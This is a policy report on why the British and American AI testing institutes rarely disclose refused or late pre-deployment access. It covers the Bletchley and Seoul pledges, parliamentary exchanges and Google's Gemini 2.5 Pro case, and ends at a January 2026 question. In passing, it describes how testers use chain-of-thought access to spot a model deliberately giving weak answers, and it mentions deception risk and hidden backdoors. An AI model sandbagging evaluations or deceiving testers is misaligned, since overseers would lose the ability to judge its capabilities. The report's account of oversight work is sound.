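# Why government AI institutes rarely say publicly when developers deny them model access

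## The institutes, the testing pledges and what counts as refused access

The AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States are government bodies that test advanced AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They look for capabilities that could endanger the public, such as help with a cyber-attack or a biological weapon, where possible before the developer releases the model. Testing a model before release requires the developer to let them examine it, which is called pre-deployment access. Neither institute can block a release or compel a developer to give this access.

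Several leading developers have promised to let governments test their models before launch. When a developer has withheld a model anyway, the public has usually learned of it from leaks, journalists or the company, and rarely from the institute. Much of that record is press reports citing unnamed officials. Whether a developer broke its promise depends on the wording, and the published promises are much vaguer than the politicians who announced them suggested.

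### Two institutes without statutory powers

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, a permanent successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team. It sits in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four subjects for its early tests: capabilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a system's safeguards, and the risk that people lose control of a system. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The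 same release announced a partnership with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on AI in public services, so the government was seeking business with a company whose models its institute tests.

AISI's authority has been limited from the start. In the founding paper, the UK government described the institute as "not a regulator", gave it no responsibility for release decisions and said it would not certify any system as safe. The paper also acknowledged that the institute's work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems", meaning the most capable models of the time. Leading companies had already pledged to give the Taskforce "priority access", but ministers could only promise to "seek" the same for AISI, its successor.

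Voluntary access has nonetheless led to a lot of testing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Marta Granados Hernández, a Google-sponsored policy fellow writing for the think tank CEPA, says the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. She also acknowledges that AISI "lacks the power to impose decisions on governments or companies".

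Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute on 1 November 2023, during the week of the British summit (CSIS, *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*). It started as the US AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025) set out the plan to turn it into CAISI. It stayed inside the department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. Its mandate now centres on national security. Hurel and colleagues note that this includes checking foreign adversaries' AI systems for security flaws and hidden backdoors.

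CAISI also works through voluntary agreements, including those with three developers described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST's website has since renamed the body the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and voluntary agreements remain among its tasks. Most of the record uses the name CAISI.

### What a tester may receive

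Access comes in degrees. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three things a developer can give or withhold: the model itself, information about it, and time.

The most limited form of access is black-box access, in which testers type requests and read the answers through the ordinary interface, as a customer would, and see nothing of the model's internal workings. A developer can let testers learn more by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The developer can also switch off the classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, or show testers the chain of thought, the working text that a model generates before it answers.

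Grey-box access adds monitoring signals, such as how the classifiers responded to each request. Testers may also see the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, and may train it further on their own data. White-box access lets them inspect and alter the model's internals directly.

The kind of access testers have determines what they can find. Suppose they want to know whether a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. If the model refuses to answer through the ordinary interface, they learn something about its safeguards but very little about its knowledge. That knowledge matters because a user may later find a way around the safeguards. Testers can measure it with a helpful-only version. The chain of thought helps them tell a refusal, or a deliberately weak answer, from real inability, and classifier signals show which layer of protection stopped the request.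 Charnock and colleagues warn of false negatives, in which a dangerous capability exists but the test misses it. They add that testers confined to the commercial product may run into request limits and so collect too few answers for a statistically sound result.

Britain's opening position in 2023 was modest by this standard. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, told MPs on 8 November 2023 that governments needed, at a minimum, to test a model in the form the public would get it (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). They would test a chatbot by using the chatbot, and would test the full model if anyone could download it. AISI was not asking for model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It did have what Clifford called "logging-free access", under which developers would not use the testers' inputs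 in any future model. This protects a government whose questions might reveal what its security services know.

Too little time can undermine a test as much as limited access can. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing firm, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that in three weeks or less, testers can usually catch obvious weaknesses but cannot design new tests, build tools suited to the model or repeat runs that failed. Deeper access partly makes up for the lack of time, since testers who can see the model's word probabilities get a firmer estimate from fewer attempts. During a longer window, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release something different from what the testers saw.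 Results that arrive after the model goes on sale cannot inform the decision to release it.

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Testers with deep access could leak trade secrets or details of the safeguards, someone could steal a tester's credentials, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. Hurel and colleagues conclude that security concerns lead developers to restrict access, though Google supported their work, which covers private testers rather than government ones. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with controlled interfaces, on-site testing and confidentiality agreements. Limited access is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, although it is good evidence that the test had limits.

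### What the companies promised at Bletchley Park

On 2 November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak closed the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) complained that until that week only the companies that built new models had tested their safety. He said that like-minded governments and AI companies had reached "a landmark agreement" to "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' consent to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models".

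The closest thing to a published text of the Bletchley agreement is the chair's statement from that day's session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It names Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The list varies between accounts. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* leaves out xAI, while Clifford spoke of nine companies, apparently counting Google and Google DeepMind as one.

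In the statement, companies and governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, and acknowledged that new models should be assessed before and after deployment. Governments accepted a role in seeing that outside evaluations happen, but mainly for models "developed within their countries", which for most of the ten companies means the US government rather than the UK's. The statement also preserves governments' responsibilities wherever a model is used. No company committed in the statement to giving AISI access to a model, by any date or in any form.

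In the days that followed, officials described a firmer commitment. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement of 9 November, the government welcomed companies' commitments to work with the new institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing of their frontier AI models". Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that all nine companies had signed up, and that they would work with governments to test for the most extreme risks before releasing their next generation of models. When Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked whether the developers had agreed to provide full access, he said the statement from the summit's second day showed they had agreed to access consistent with such testing, but the chair's statement contains no such sentence. He also said that the agreement was non-binding and that in theory the companies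 could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

No detailed text signed by the companies is publicly known. Clifford said the government was still negotiating separate access agreements, "very complex documents", with three leading developers, and any precise terms would presumably be in those. The company leaders quoted in the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* praised the new institute without mentioning early access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind looked forward to robust safety tests, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to "partnering closely". In the same press release, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

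A political understanding probably did exist. Within a week of the session, Sunak, Clifford and the ministerial statement had all described testing before release as something the companies had agreed to. But the public cannot tell whether "next generation" meant the models expected in 2024 or every later one, whether a company had to offer a model unprompted, or how long and how deeply AISI could expect to test.

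### The Seoul commitments

Six months later, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to a written text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More had joined by February 2025, according to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has an unofficial copy of the full wording under the same title, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

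Under the clause on outside testing, developers' risk assessments should "consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". The signatories named "independent third-party evaluators, their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate" as possible sources of such results.

Almost every part of this leaves the choice to the developer. To "consider" results is a lighter duty than to arrange a test. The text sets no standard for "as appropriate", so the company decides what that means. The evaluators are only examples, so using a private firm satisfies the commitment as well as using a state institute. The text defines "home governments" as those of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta is the United States. AISI is therefore covered only if the company chooses it as a third party or the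 US government deems it an appropriate body.

Two other passages matter more. The signatories affirmed their commitment to "internal and external red-teaming" for severe threats. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. They therefore promised some outside scrutiny, though again without specifying a government or a deadline. They also promised to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. A developer could satisfy that clause by stating openly that no government had tested its model.

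### Five situations behind "denied access"

Headlines about denied access can refer to five quite different events, and only some of them breach a pledge.

The clearest case is outright refusal, where an institute asks for a model before launch and the developer says no. This breaches the Bletchley agreement if the company attended the summit and Sunak described the agreement correctly. It may not breach the Seoul commitments, provided the developer used another outside tester.

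A developer may also agree to a test but deliver the model only after launch. This breaks the promise of testing models "before they are released", in Sunak's words, even if the company cooperates fully afterwards. Delivery a few days before launch is harder to judge, because it technically keeps the promise but can leave the testers too little time to find anything.

Partial access is the hardest to call a breach, because no published pledge specifies helpful-only versions, classifier signals or a number of days of access. A company that gives AISI only its public chatbot has met the minimum that Clifford described to MPs. Testing with only that access may miss the capabilities AISI is looking for.

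The institute has limited staff and chooses what to examine, so it sometimes doesn't ask for access. In 2023, it chose not to request model weights. An untested model therefore doesn't show that the developer refused access. If the institute never asked, the developer broke no pledge unless it had a duty to offer access unprompted, which the Bletchley statement doesn't address.

Finally, another government may block access, for example if an American developer is willing to show AISI a model but officials in Washington object. The company has not then broken its pledge in any ordinary sense. Its government probably hasn't broken one either, because the states at Bletchley made only a general commitment to collaborate on testing, and agreed to share results only where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

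From outside, all five cases look the same on launch day, because the model is on sale and no institute has published a result. The people who know which one happened work for the developer, the institute or the government that objected. The Seoul signatories accepted a loose duty to explain their dealings with outside testers. In AISI's founding paper, the UK government promised that the institute would share its findings with the public "as appropriate", but made no provision for models the institute never received. This leaves it unclear who should tell the public when a developer refuses access.

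## The 2024 reports of refused access in Britain and Parliament's call for names

The question of who should tell the public about refused access first came up in Britain in the spring of 2024. In April, Politico reported that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet given AISI access to their unreleased models, more than five months after the Bletchley summit. A committee of MPs then asked the government to name any developer that had refused. After a general election, the new government replied in January 2025 that many details of AISI's work were commercially sensitive.

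Ministers were relying on the Bletchley agreement in place of a law. Michelle Donelan, then the Technology Secretary, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December 2023 that the government planned no AI bill in that parliamentary session. She said legislation took about a year on average, and the next models would come out within six months. In the meantime, she could point to the "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing" and an institute ready to evaluate models.

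### Developers' complaints in February 2024

In February 2024 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported friction between AI companies and AISI over the institute's tests. According to China Daily's account of the story, the companies had volunteered for the tests and now wanted to know how long they would take and what would happen if AISI found a fault. Sources close to the companies urged the institute to speed up and noted that no law obliged a developer to change or delay a product because of AISI's results.

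Matt Clifford had described the commercial pressure behind such complaints three months earlier. He told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, when no other significant company offered a similar chatbot. Now that OpenAI had rivals, he expected very strong pressure to release the next version early. A government test of unknown length delays release further, so a developer could support testing in principle and still resist a particular test.

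Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, defended the institute by saying that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released" and that AISI was "putting that into practice", according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. The institute had just published a progress report confirming that it had begun testing. techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, said this work included tests before deployment.

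AISI did not say which models it was testing, but it explained how it chose them. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the institute estimated the risk that a system had harmful capabilities from information such as the computing power used to train it and how accessible it would be. On those criteria, the next flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were obvious candidates, so AISI was probably interested in testing them.

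None of this is a report of refused access, since a company that asks how long a test will last may well intend to take part. But the complaints suggest that three months after the summit, developers and AISI had not settled a timetable or what should follow from a bad result, both of which the published Bletchley statement had left open.

### The question in the Commons and Politico's report

On 17 April 2024 Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, told Donelan in the House of Commons that new and more sophisticated models were imminent. He asked whether AISI had had access to them "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and whether developers had made any changes the institute requested.

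Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024) records Donelan's reply. She said AISI was the first institute in the world to test models both before and after deployment, "in line with the agreement we made at Bletchley Park". She would not say which models, because that was "highly commercially sensitive information". In answer to Clark's second question, she said the government expected "relevant action to be taken" where testers found risks. She added that developers were responsible for making their models safe and that the government was "committed to holding them to account".

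Clark had asked about all the forthcoming models, but Donelan's answer would have been accurate even if AISI had been testing just one of them. Her reason for secrecy also applied only to "which models we are testing". This is fair for an unreleased product, since confirming a test could tell competitors that a launch was near. It is less obvious why the same reason should protect a developer that had declined to hand over a model, and Donelan did not say whether any had.

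Politico published *Rishi Sunak struggles to implement his 'landmark' AI testing deal* two days later, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. In the committee's summary, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed testing before release, for its Gemini model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI "had yet to grant access" to unreleased models. The committee did not say who had told Politico this and did not independently confirm it.

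The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, read the article more pessimistically than the committee did. Its newsletter said the reporting suggested that the Bletchley commitments "have fallen through". It also said the three companies had "all failed to share their models" with AISI before deployment. This implied that the companies had already missed their chance, whereas the committee's wording left room for them to grant access later.

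The newsletter pointed to Anthropic's Claude 3, which it called the most powerful language model available to the public. Anthropic had already released the model, so if AISI did not have access to it before the launch, a pre-deployment test was no longer possible. Developers could still keep the promise for models that were in development in April 2024.

Even if Politico's report was right in every detail, it does not show that three companies had refused access. Neither the committee's summary nor the newsletter's establishes that AISI had asked each company for a particular model and been refused. The February complaints make it at least as likely that the two sides were still arguing about terms when the models came out, which would count as delayed access.

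Geography may also have played a part. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, as the Center for AI Safety noted, while the other three companies are American. The Bletchley statement had given governments a role in outside testing mainly for models developed in their own countries. Access from Google DeepMind alone fits a narrow reading of the statement, under which American developers were expected to give early access to the US government rather than Britain's. But one company's cooperation is not enough to show that anyone read it that way.

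Six months after the Bletchley agreement, the public had no published result from which to judge whether the agreement was working. On 20 May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, AISI released the findings of tests it had run in April on five models. AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* lists the subjects of the tests as cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, and describes the models as publicly available. AISI could have tested such models without any special promise from their developers. The joint testing exercise that the British and American governments had announced in April was also to use a publicly accessible model.

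Some outside critics already considered voluntary access inadequate. The week before the Seoul summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute, argued in *Safety first?* that AISI's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It wanted new statutory powers to replace the voluntary arrangement, and it wanted each sector's regulators to help design tests of how AI behaves in particular settings.

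### The committee's call for names

Clark's committee, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published its final report on 28 May 2024, weeks before the general election, and addressed it to the next government. Its central request on access was that "if any developers have refused access", which it said "would represent a contravention of the reported agreement" at Bletchley Park, "the Government should name them and detail their justification for doing so".

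The MPs also made a broader request, that the government confirm "which models the Institute has been unable to secure access to" and give the reason. This would have covered cases in which nobody had refused, such as a test that came too late because lawyers were still negotiating, or a model that a foreign government had kept from AISI. A full answer would have let the public distinguish a company that had refused access from one that had been slow to grant it.

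In a third request, the committee asked for a list of the models AISI had tested before deployment, the nature of the tests and a summary of the findings. It also asked whether developers had changed their models as a result, and whether any had declined to make a change AISI requested. Clark had asked Donelan about such changes in April and received only her general assurance.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had little evidence that developers had refused access. Clifford's evidence and the published chair's statement from the summit showed that the government believed it had an agreement. The committee cited Politico's article for the claim that developers were not honouring it, and also noted that Donelan had not confirmed in the Commons which models AISI would test before release. The committee's inquiry page lists Donelan's appearance on 13 December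 2023, four months before the article, as the latest oral evidence. The MPs therefore never held a hearing where they could put Politico's claims to AISI or the companies.

The parliamentary committee was careful in its report about the claims of refused access. It wrote that it was "concerned by suggestions" that AISI could not get unreleased models, and that "if true" this would undermine AISI's mission and its ability to increase public trust. It was similarly cautious about what the companies had promised, calling the agreement "reported".

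The committee was much less cautious when it publicised the report. Its press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, dropped the word "reported" and called a refusal a contravention of "the agreement". Clark said in the same notice that the summit had produced an agreement "that developers would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute". He wanted the next government to name any developers "who do not submit their models for pre-deployment safety testing", which could include a company that had not refused access because AISI never approached it.

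The trade press went further. In *MPs on AI*, published in Professional Security Magazine, Rowe wrote that AISI "has been unable to access some developers' models", as though the committee had established it. The claim came from one news outlet's reporting, and no new evidence had been added.

Still, the committee had good reasons to ask for names, even though it was unsure whether any developer had refused access. An official, Emran Mian, had told it in November 2023 that the state tested models partly so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". If a developer can withhold a model without anyone outside finding out, the company is again the only one assessing it. Naming developers that refused access would at least have caused them some embarrassment for breaking a voluntary promise, when the government could impose no legal penalty.

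Names would also have helped Parliament decide whether to pass a law. The committee advised the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' existing powers and developers' voluntary commitments proved insufficient. MPs could hardly judge the commitments without knowing which companies had kept them. Donelan had argued in December that legislating too early could stifle innovation and that the government needed evidence first. AISI's experience of asking for models was relevant evidence.

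### The government's reply in January 2025

Labour won the election in July 2024 and Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as prime minister. In *From Sunak to Starmer*, GZERO Media expected the new government to approach AI legislation differently from the Conservatives. The committee also had a new chair, Chi Onwurah, to whom the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) was addressing its letters by January 2025. Ministers who had not negotiated the Bletchley agreement therefore had to answer the recommendation, and the MP who had pressed for names no longer led the committee.

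Before the reply came, officials gave a more favourable account of access. Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, reported for the news service MLex that AISI had tested 16 models over the past year, one of them from OpenAI. Officials said that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading". The officials wanted to work with more companies and thought the promised legislation would make this easier.

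This suggests that relations with OpenAI and Anthropic had improved since April, or had never been as bad as Politico implied. It is unclear how many of the 16 tests took place before release, because AISI may have counted the five models in the May results, which were already public. The officials did not mention Meta, but they were giving examples, so the omission proves nothing.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's response as HC 591 on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the recommendation. *Governance of AI*, Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, lists among the committee's requests an account of any models AISI had been unable to access, with the reasons. In his paraphrase, the government answered that AISI continued to work with multiple developers and other safety institutes, but that many of the details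 were commercially sensitive and it could not publish them.

According to *Governance of AI*, by the law firm Wiggin, the response did say more generally that work was continuing on "securing access agreements" with leading developers for tests before and after deployment. Clifford had told the committee in November 2023 that the institute already had agreements with companies on model access. Fourteen months later, the government still had others to conclude, or perhaps old ones to renew or extend. This is the closest the response comes to supporting the view that the 2024 reports reflected unsettled terms rather than outright refusals, but it is also consistent with one or more developers refusing to agree.

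The government seems not to have answered the request for names. The accounts by Whittaker and Wiggin, and SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), mention no developer that refused, no model that AISI failed to obtain and no company's justification. They mention no denial either. The committee's question was conditional, so the government could have answered that no developer had refused. A lawyer summarising the reply would probably have noticed such a statement, because it would have contradicted the press reports that prompted the recommendation.

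Commercial sensitivity is a stronger reason to refuse some of the committee's requests than others. Detailed findings could reveal how a developer's safeguards work and how to get around them, and a list of models under test could expose launch plans. Neither concern applies much to Claude 3, which had been on the market since March 2024. The government could have confirmed whether AISI received that model before launch without publishing anything about its design. Naming a company that withheld a model would not reveal trade secrets, though publishing its justification might.

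Officials had also been willing to name companies two months earlier, when they told MLex which developers had come forward. A company may welcome a statement that it cooperates and object to one that it does not, so the two positions are not strictly inconsistent. But if it was acceptable to name cooperating developers, the government needed a further reason to withhold the names of uncooperative ones, and the summaries of its response contain none.

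The new ministers might have found an honest answer awkward in January 2025 for reasons other than secrecy. They would have been naming companies for something that happened under their predecessors, possibly after those companies had changed course. The agreement's terms were also vague enough for a developer to dispute the accusation. But the government gave a reason very close to the one Donelan had given in April 2024, so the change of party did not make policy on this point more open.

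The government instead promised to consult on legislation that would place, in the words Wiggin quotes, "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". Whittaker expected the consultation in the spring of 2025. The government also said it would put AISI on a statutory footing, meaning that an act of Parliament would establish the institute and define its role. According to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the purpose was to strengthen AISI's role in leading "voluntary collaboration with AI developers". A later government would find it harder to abolish a statutory institute, but developers could keep declining its requests for models unless the act also gave it the power to demand them.

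## Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and who disclosed its late testing

Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only company that had let AISI test a model before release. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, before AISI had received it. In July, a minister answered two parliamentary questions about Google's safety promises, including one that named the model, without mentioning when AISI got it. The public found out on 29 August, when Google told TIME magazine that AISI had received the model only after its release.

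The evidence is better than for the 2024 reports because it comes from a company spokesperson rather than unnamed officials. It is still incomplete, since Google did not say how long after the release AISI received the model, and nobody has said whether AISI had asked for it earlier.

### The release and the missing safety report

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" version and claimed that it beat rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a system card, which Google calls a model card. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model internally before release and that a safety report was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the spokesperson had not addressed their questions about whether AISI or the American institute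 had evaluated the model. They had reason to ask because Google had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini.

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the missing card to the news site TechCrunch on 3 April. According to TIME, she said that Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them before the production launch. She said Google would publish the card at that launch and had already run the safety tests. But days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions according to TIME.

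Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card listed a report on dangerous capabilities as "coming soon". Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and saw in it a "race to the bottom" on safety and transparency. Other developers were also late. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool that year, and in late August TIME found that xAI had still published none for Grok 4, released in July.

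On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that mentioned "third party external testers" for the first time. Google's updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) of 9 May says these testers examined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it gives only the results of Google's own tests. It does not name the testers or make clear whether any government was among them.

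In June Google described the outside testing in more detail in its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Google had paid a small set of independent groups, including "civil society and commercial organizations", to look for risks ranging from cyber-attacks to radicalisation. They had black-box access for "a number of weeks" through AI Studio, Google's website for developers, and could turn off the safety filters only as far as that site allowed. They focused on a version dated 6 May, six weeks after the first public release, and did not test the final one. Their tests therefore probably played no part in the decision to release the model in March. Google again did not identify AISI as a tester, though the word "including" did not rule out a government body.

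### The written answers of July 2025

PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the rapid development of AI, took up the case. On its campaign page, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, it announced a protest for 30 June and said it expected more than 100 people. Around the same time, MPs began putting written questions to Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary.

The first, dated 24 June, asked whether Kyle would discuss with Google its compliance with the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, a junior minister in his department, replied for the government on 2 July: "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements" (Clark 2025, *Google*). She added that AISI had "ongoing discussions" with all major developers, including Google DeepMind, about their frontier AI frameworks, which are companies' policies for managing severe risks. The government also welcomed Google's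 "recently published framework", which prioritised the risk of deception by AI models, and the company's plans to publish safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe.

On 2 July, an MP asked a more pointed question about what assessment Kyle had made of Google's compliance "in relation to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model". Feryal Clark's second *Google* answer (2025), dated 7 July, repeated the first word for word and did not mention the model. The same day, she answered a question about all the Seoul signatories with the same text, leaving out the passage praising Google (Feryal Clark, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

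Neither answer about Google covered whether or when AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark also did not say whether Google had complied, and expecting companies to keep their promises is compatible with either conclusion. The framework she welcomed was probably the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google had updated in February to cover deception. If so, Google published it before releasing the model, so it could not show how the company had handled the release.

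The MPs had not asked when AISI got access, so Clark did not refuse to say. But answering the second question required an assessment of one model, and any serious assessment would have covered outside testing. AISI is part of the department that wrote the answers, as Clark noted, so officials there could have asked their colleagues whether the institute had the model before 25 March. It is not public whether anyone did so or told Clark the result.

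### The lawmakers' letter and Google's disclosure

On 29 August PauseAI UK published an open letter from 60 lawmakers to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, after first sharing it with TIME. The signatories included the former Defence Secretary Des Browne, the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. They came from several parties and from both Westminster and the devolved legislatures. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories. Joseph Miller, the group's director, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies and had chosen Google because DeepMind was based nearby, in London.

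The lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They objected mainly that Google had released the model without a safety report and then refused to confirm whether AISI had taken part in testing. They did not accuse Google of giving AISI the model late, presumably because they did not know it had. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to commit to a timetable for safety reports, and to name the government agencies and private testers for each model, with exact dates.

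Google partly met the last request in its reply to TIME. A spokesperson said the company had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. TIME also reported that, according to Google, AISI did not get the model until after the March release. The magazine paraphrased Google on this point and did not quote it.

The disclosure came 157 days after the release. AISI could have received the model the day after the release or several months later. Its findings could still have influenced the version that Google finished in June if it had the model in April, but not if it received the model in July.

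Google's statement to Fortune the same day gave a more favourable impression. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, quoted a spokesperson as saying that "as part of our development process" Google's models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google gave TIME the same statement. It may be accurate, because Google kept developing the model after March, but most readers would take it to mean that AISI had tested the model before the public could use it. Nolan's article does not report when AISI received the model.

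Neither TIME nor Fortune quotes AISI. The institute appears not to have said publicly when it received the model, either before or after Google's disclosure.

### Whether late access broke a pledge

In a detailed background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI argued that Google had violated the "spirit" of the first Seoul commitment, on assessing risks before deployment, and had explicitly violated the eighth, on explaining the role of outsiders.

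Google rejected the accusation, telling TIME and Fortune that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It had earlier called any suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate", according to Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*. Evaluators outside the development team had tested the model before release, and an internal safety council reviewed such results when it made release decisions. Google also said that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that the new model was unlikely to reach any of the danger levels in its framework.

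That forecast held, though only narrowly for cyber-attacks. The March version crossed Google's early-warning threshold for helping people carry out cyber-attacks, which the company sets well below the danger level. Google responded by testing cyber capabilities more often and speeding up work on its safeguards. There is no evidence that AISI's late access to the model harmed the public, but an independent test before release would have been useful for a model this close to a threshold.

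Part of the dispute depends on when Google deployed the model. If an "experimental" release does not count as deployment, Google had until the production launch to finish its assessment. The Seoul text does not define deployment. The lawmakers argued that a model is deployed "in every meaningful sense" once anyone on the internet can use it. Their argument is stronger, because Google wanted as many people as possible to use the model. Google also explained in the May card that the model it had called a "Preview" in April was the "Experimental" one from 25 March, so the label meant little technically.

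Even on the lawmakers' definition, giving AISI the model late probably did not break the first Seoul commitment. Google had to assess risks before deployment, and says it did. The commitment left the choice of outside testers to the company. Google DeepMind's London headquarters makes no difference, because the signatory was its American parent. Google has not said whether the American institute tested the model. PauseAI was right to speak only of the commitment's spirit, since Google seems to have released the model without any outside test results to consider.

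The case under the eighth commitment is stronger. The seventh lets a company withhold information that is commercially sensitive or would increase risk, as AGORA's copy of the text shows, but the eighth has no such exception. Google did not answer Fortune's question in April, and its later documents mentioned outside testers without saying whether any were from a government. Google could reply that the commitment sets no deadline and requires a general account of its practice, which the June report gave in some detail. But that account left out AISI's part, which did not become public until August, so for those five months Google did not do what it had promised.

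Late access conflicts most directly with the Bletchley agreement as Rishi Sunak announced it. But the published statement set no such deadline, and neither the lawmakers' letter nor Google's reply relied on it. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that access was delayed, in breach of what ministers said the companies had agreed, but not that Google refused a request.

### What the government said afterwards

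The government did not publicly correct or expand on Google's account in the parliamentary answers that followed. On 28 October 2025, Kanishka Narayan, by then a junior minister in the department, answered a question about making tests before deployment compulsory. He said that AISI evaluated models "both pre and post deployment" in voluntary collaboration with developers (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). This was true of AISI's work as a whole, but he did not tell MPs which models AISI had received late.

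Relations with Google seem to have remained good. An MP asking a question in January 2026 assumed that Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 3 to AISI before release. The government had also signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the House of Lords, described it as non-binding (Lloyd 2025, *Google*). In February 2026 she told peers that Google DeepMind would give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" (Lloyd 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), but she did not say whether this meant access before release.

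## The British government's refusal in January 2026 to list the models it can test

On 2 January 2026 an MP asked the government whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had each given AISI access to their most recent frontier models before public release, equivalent to the access the MP assumed Google DeepMind had given for testing Gemini 3. Earlier questions had left this open.

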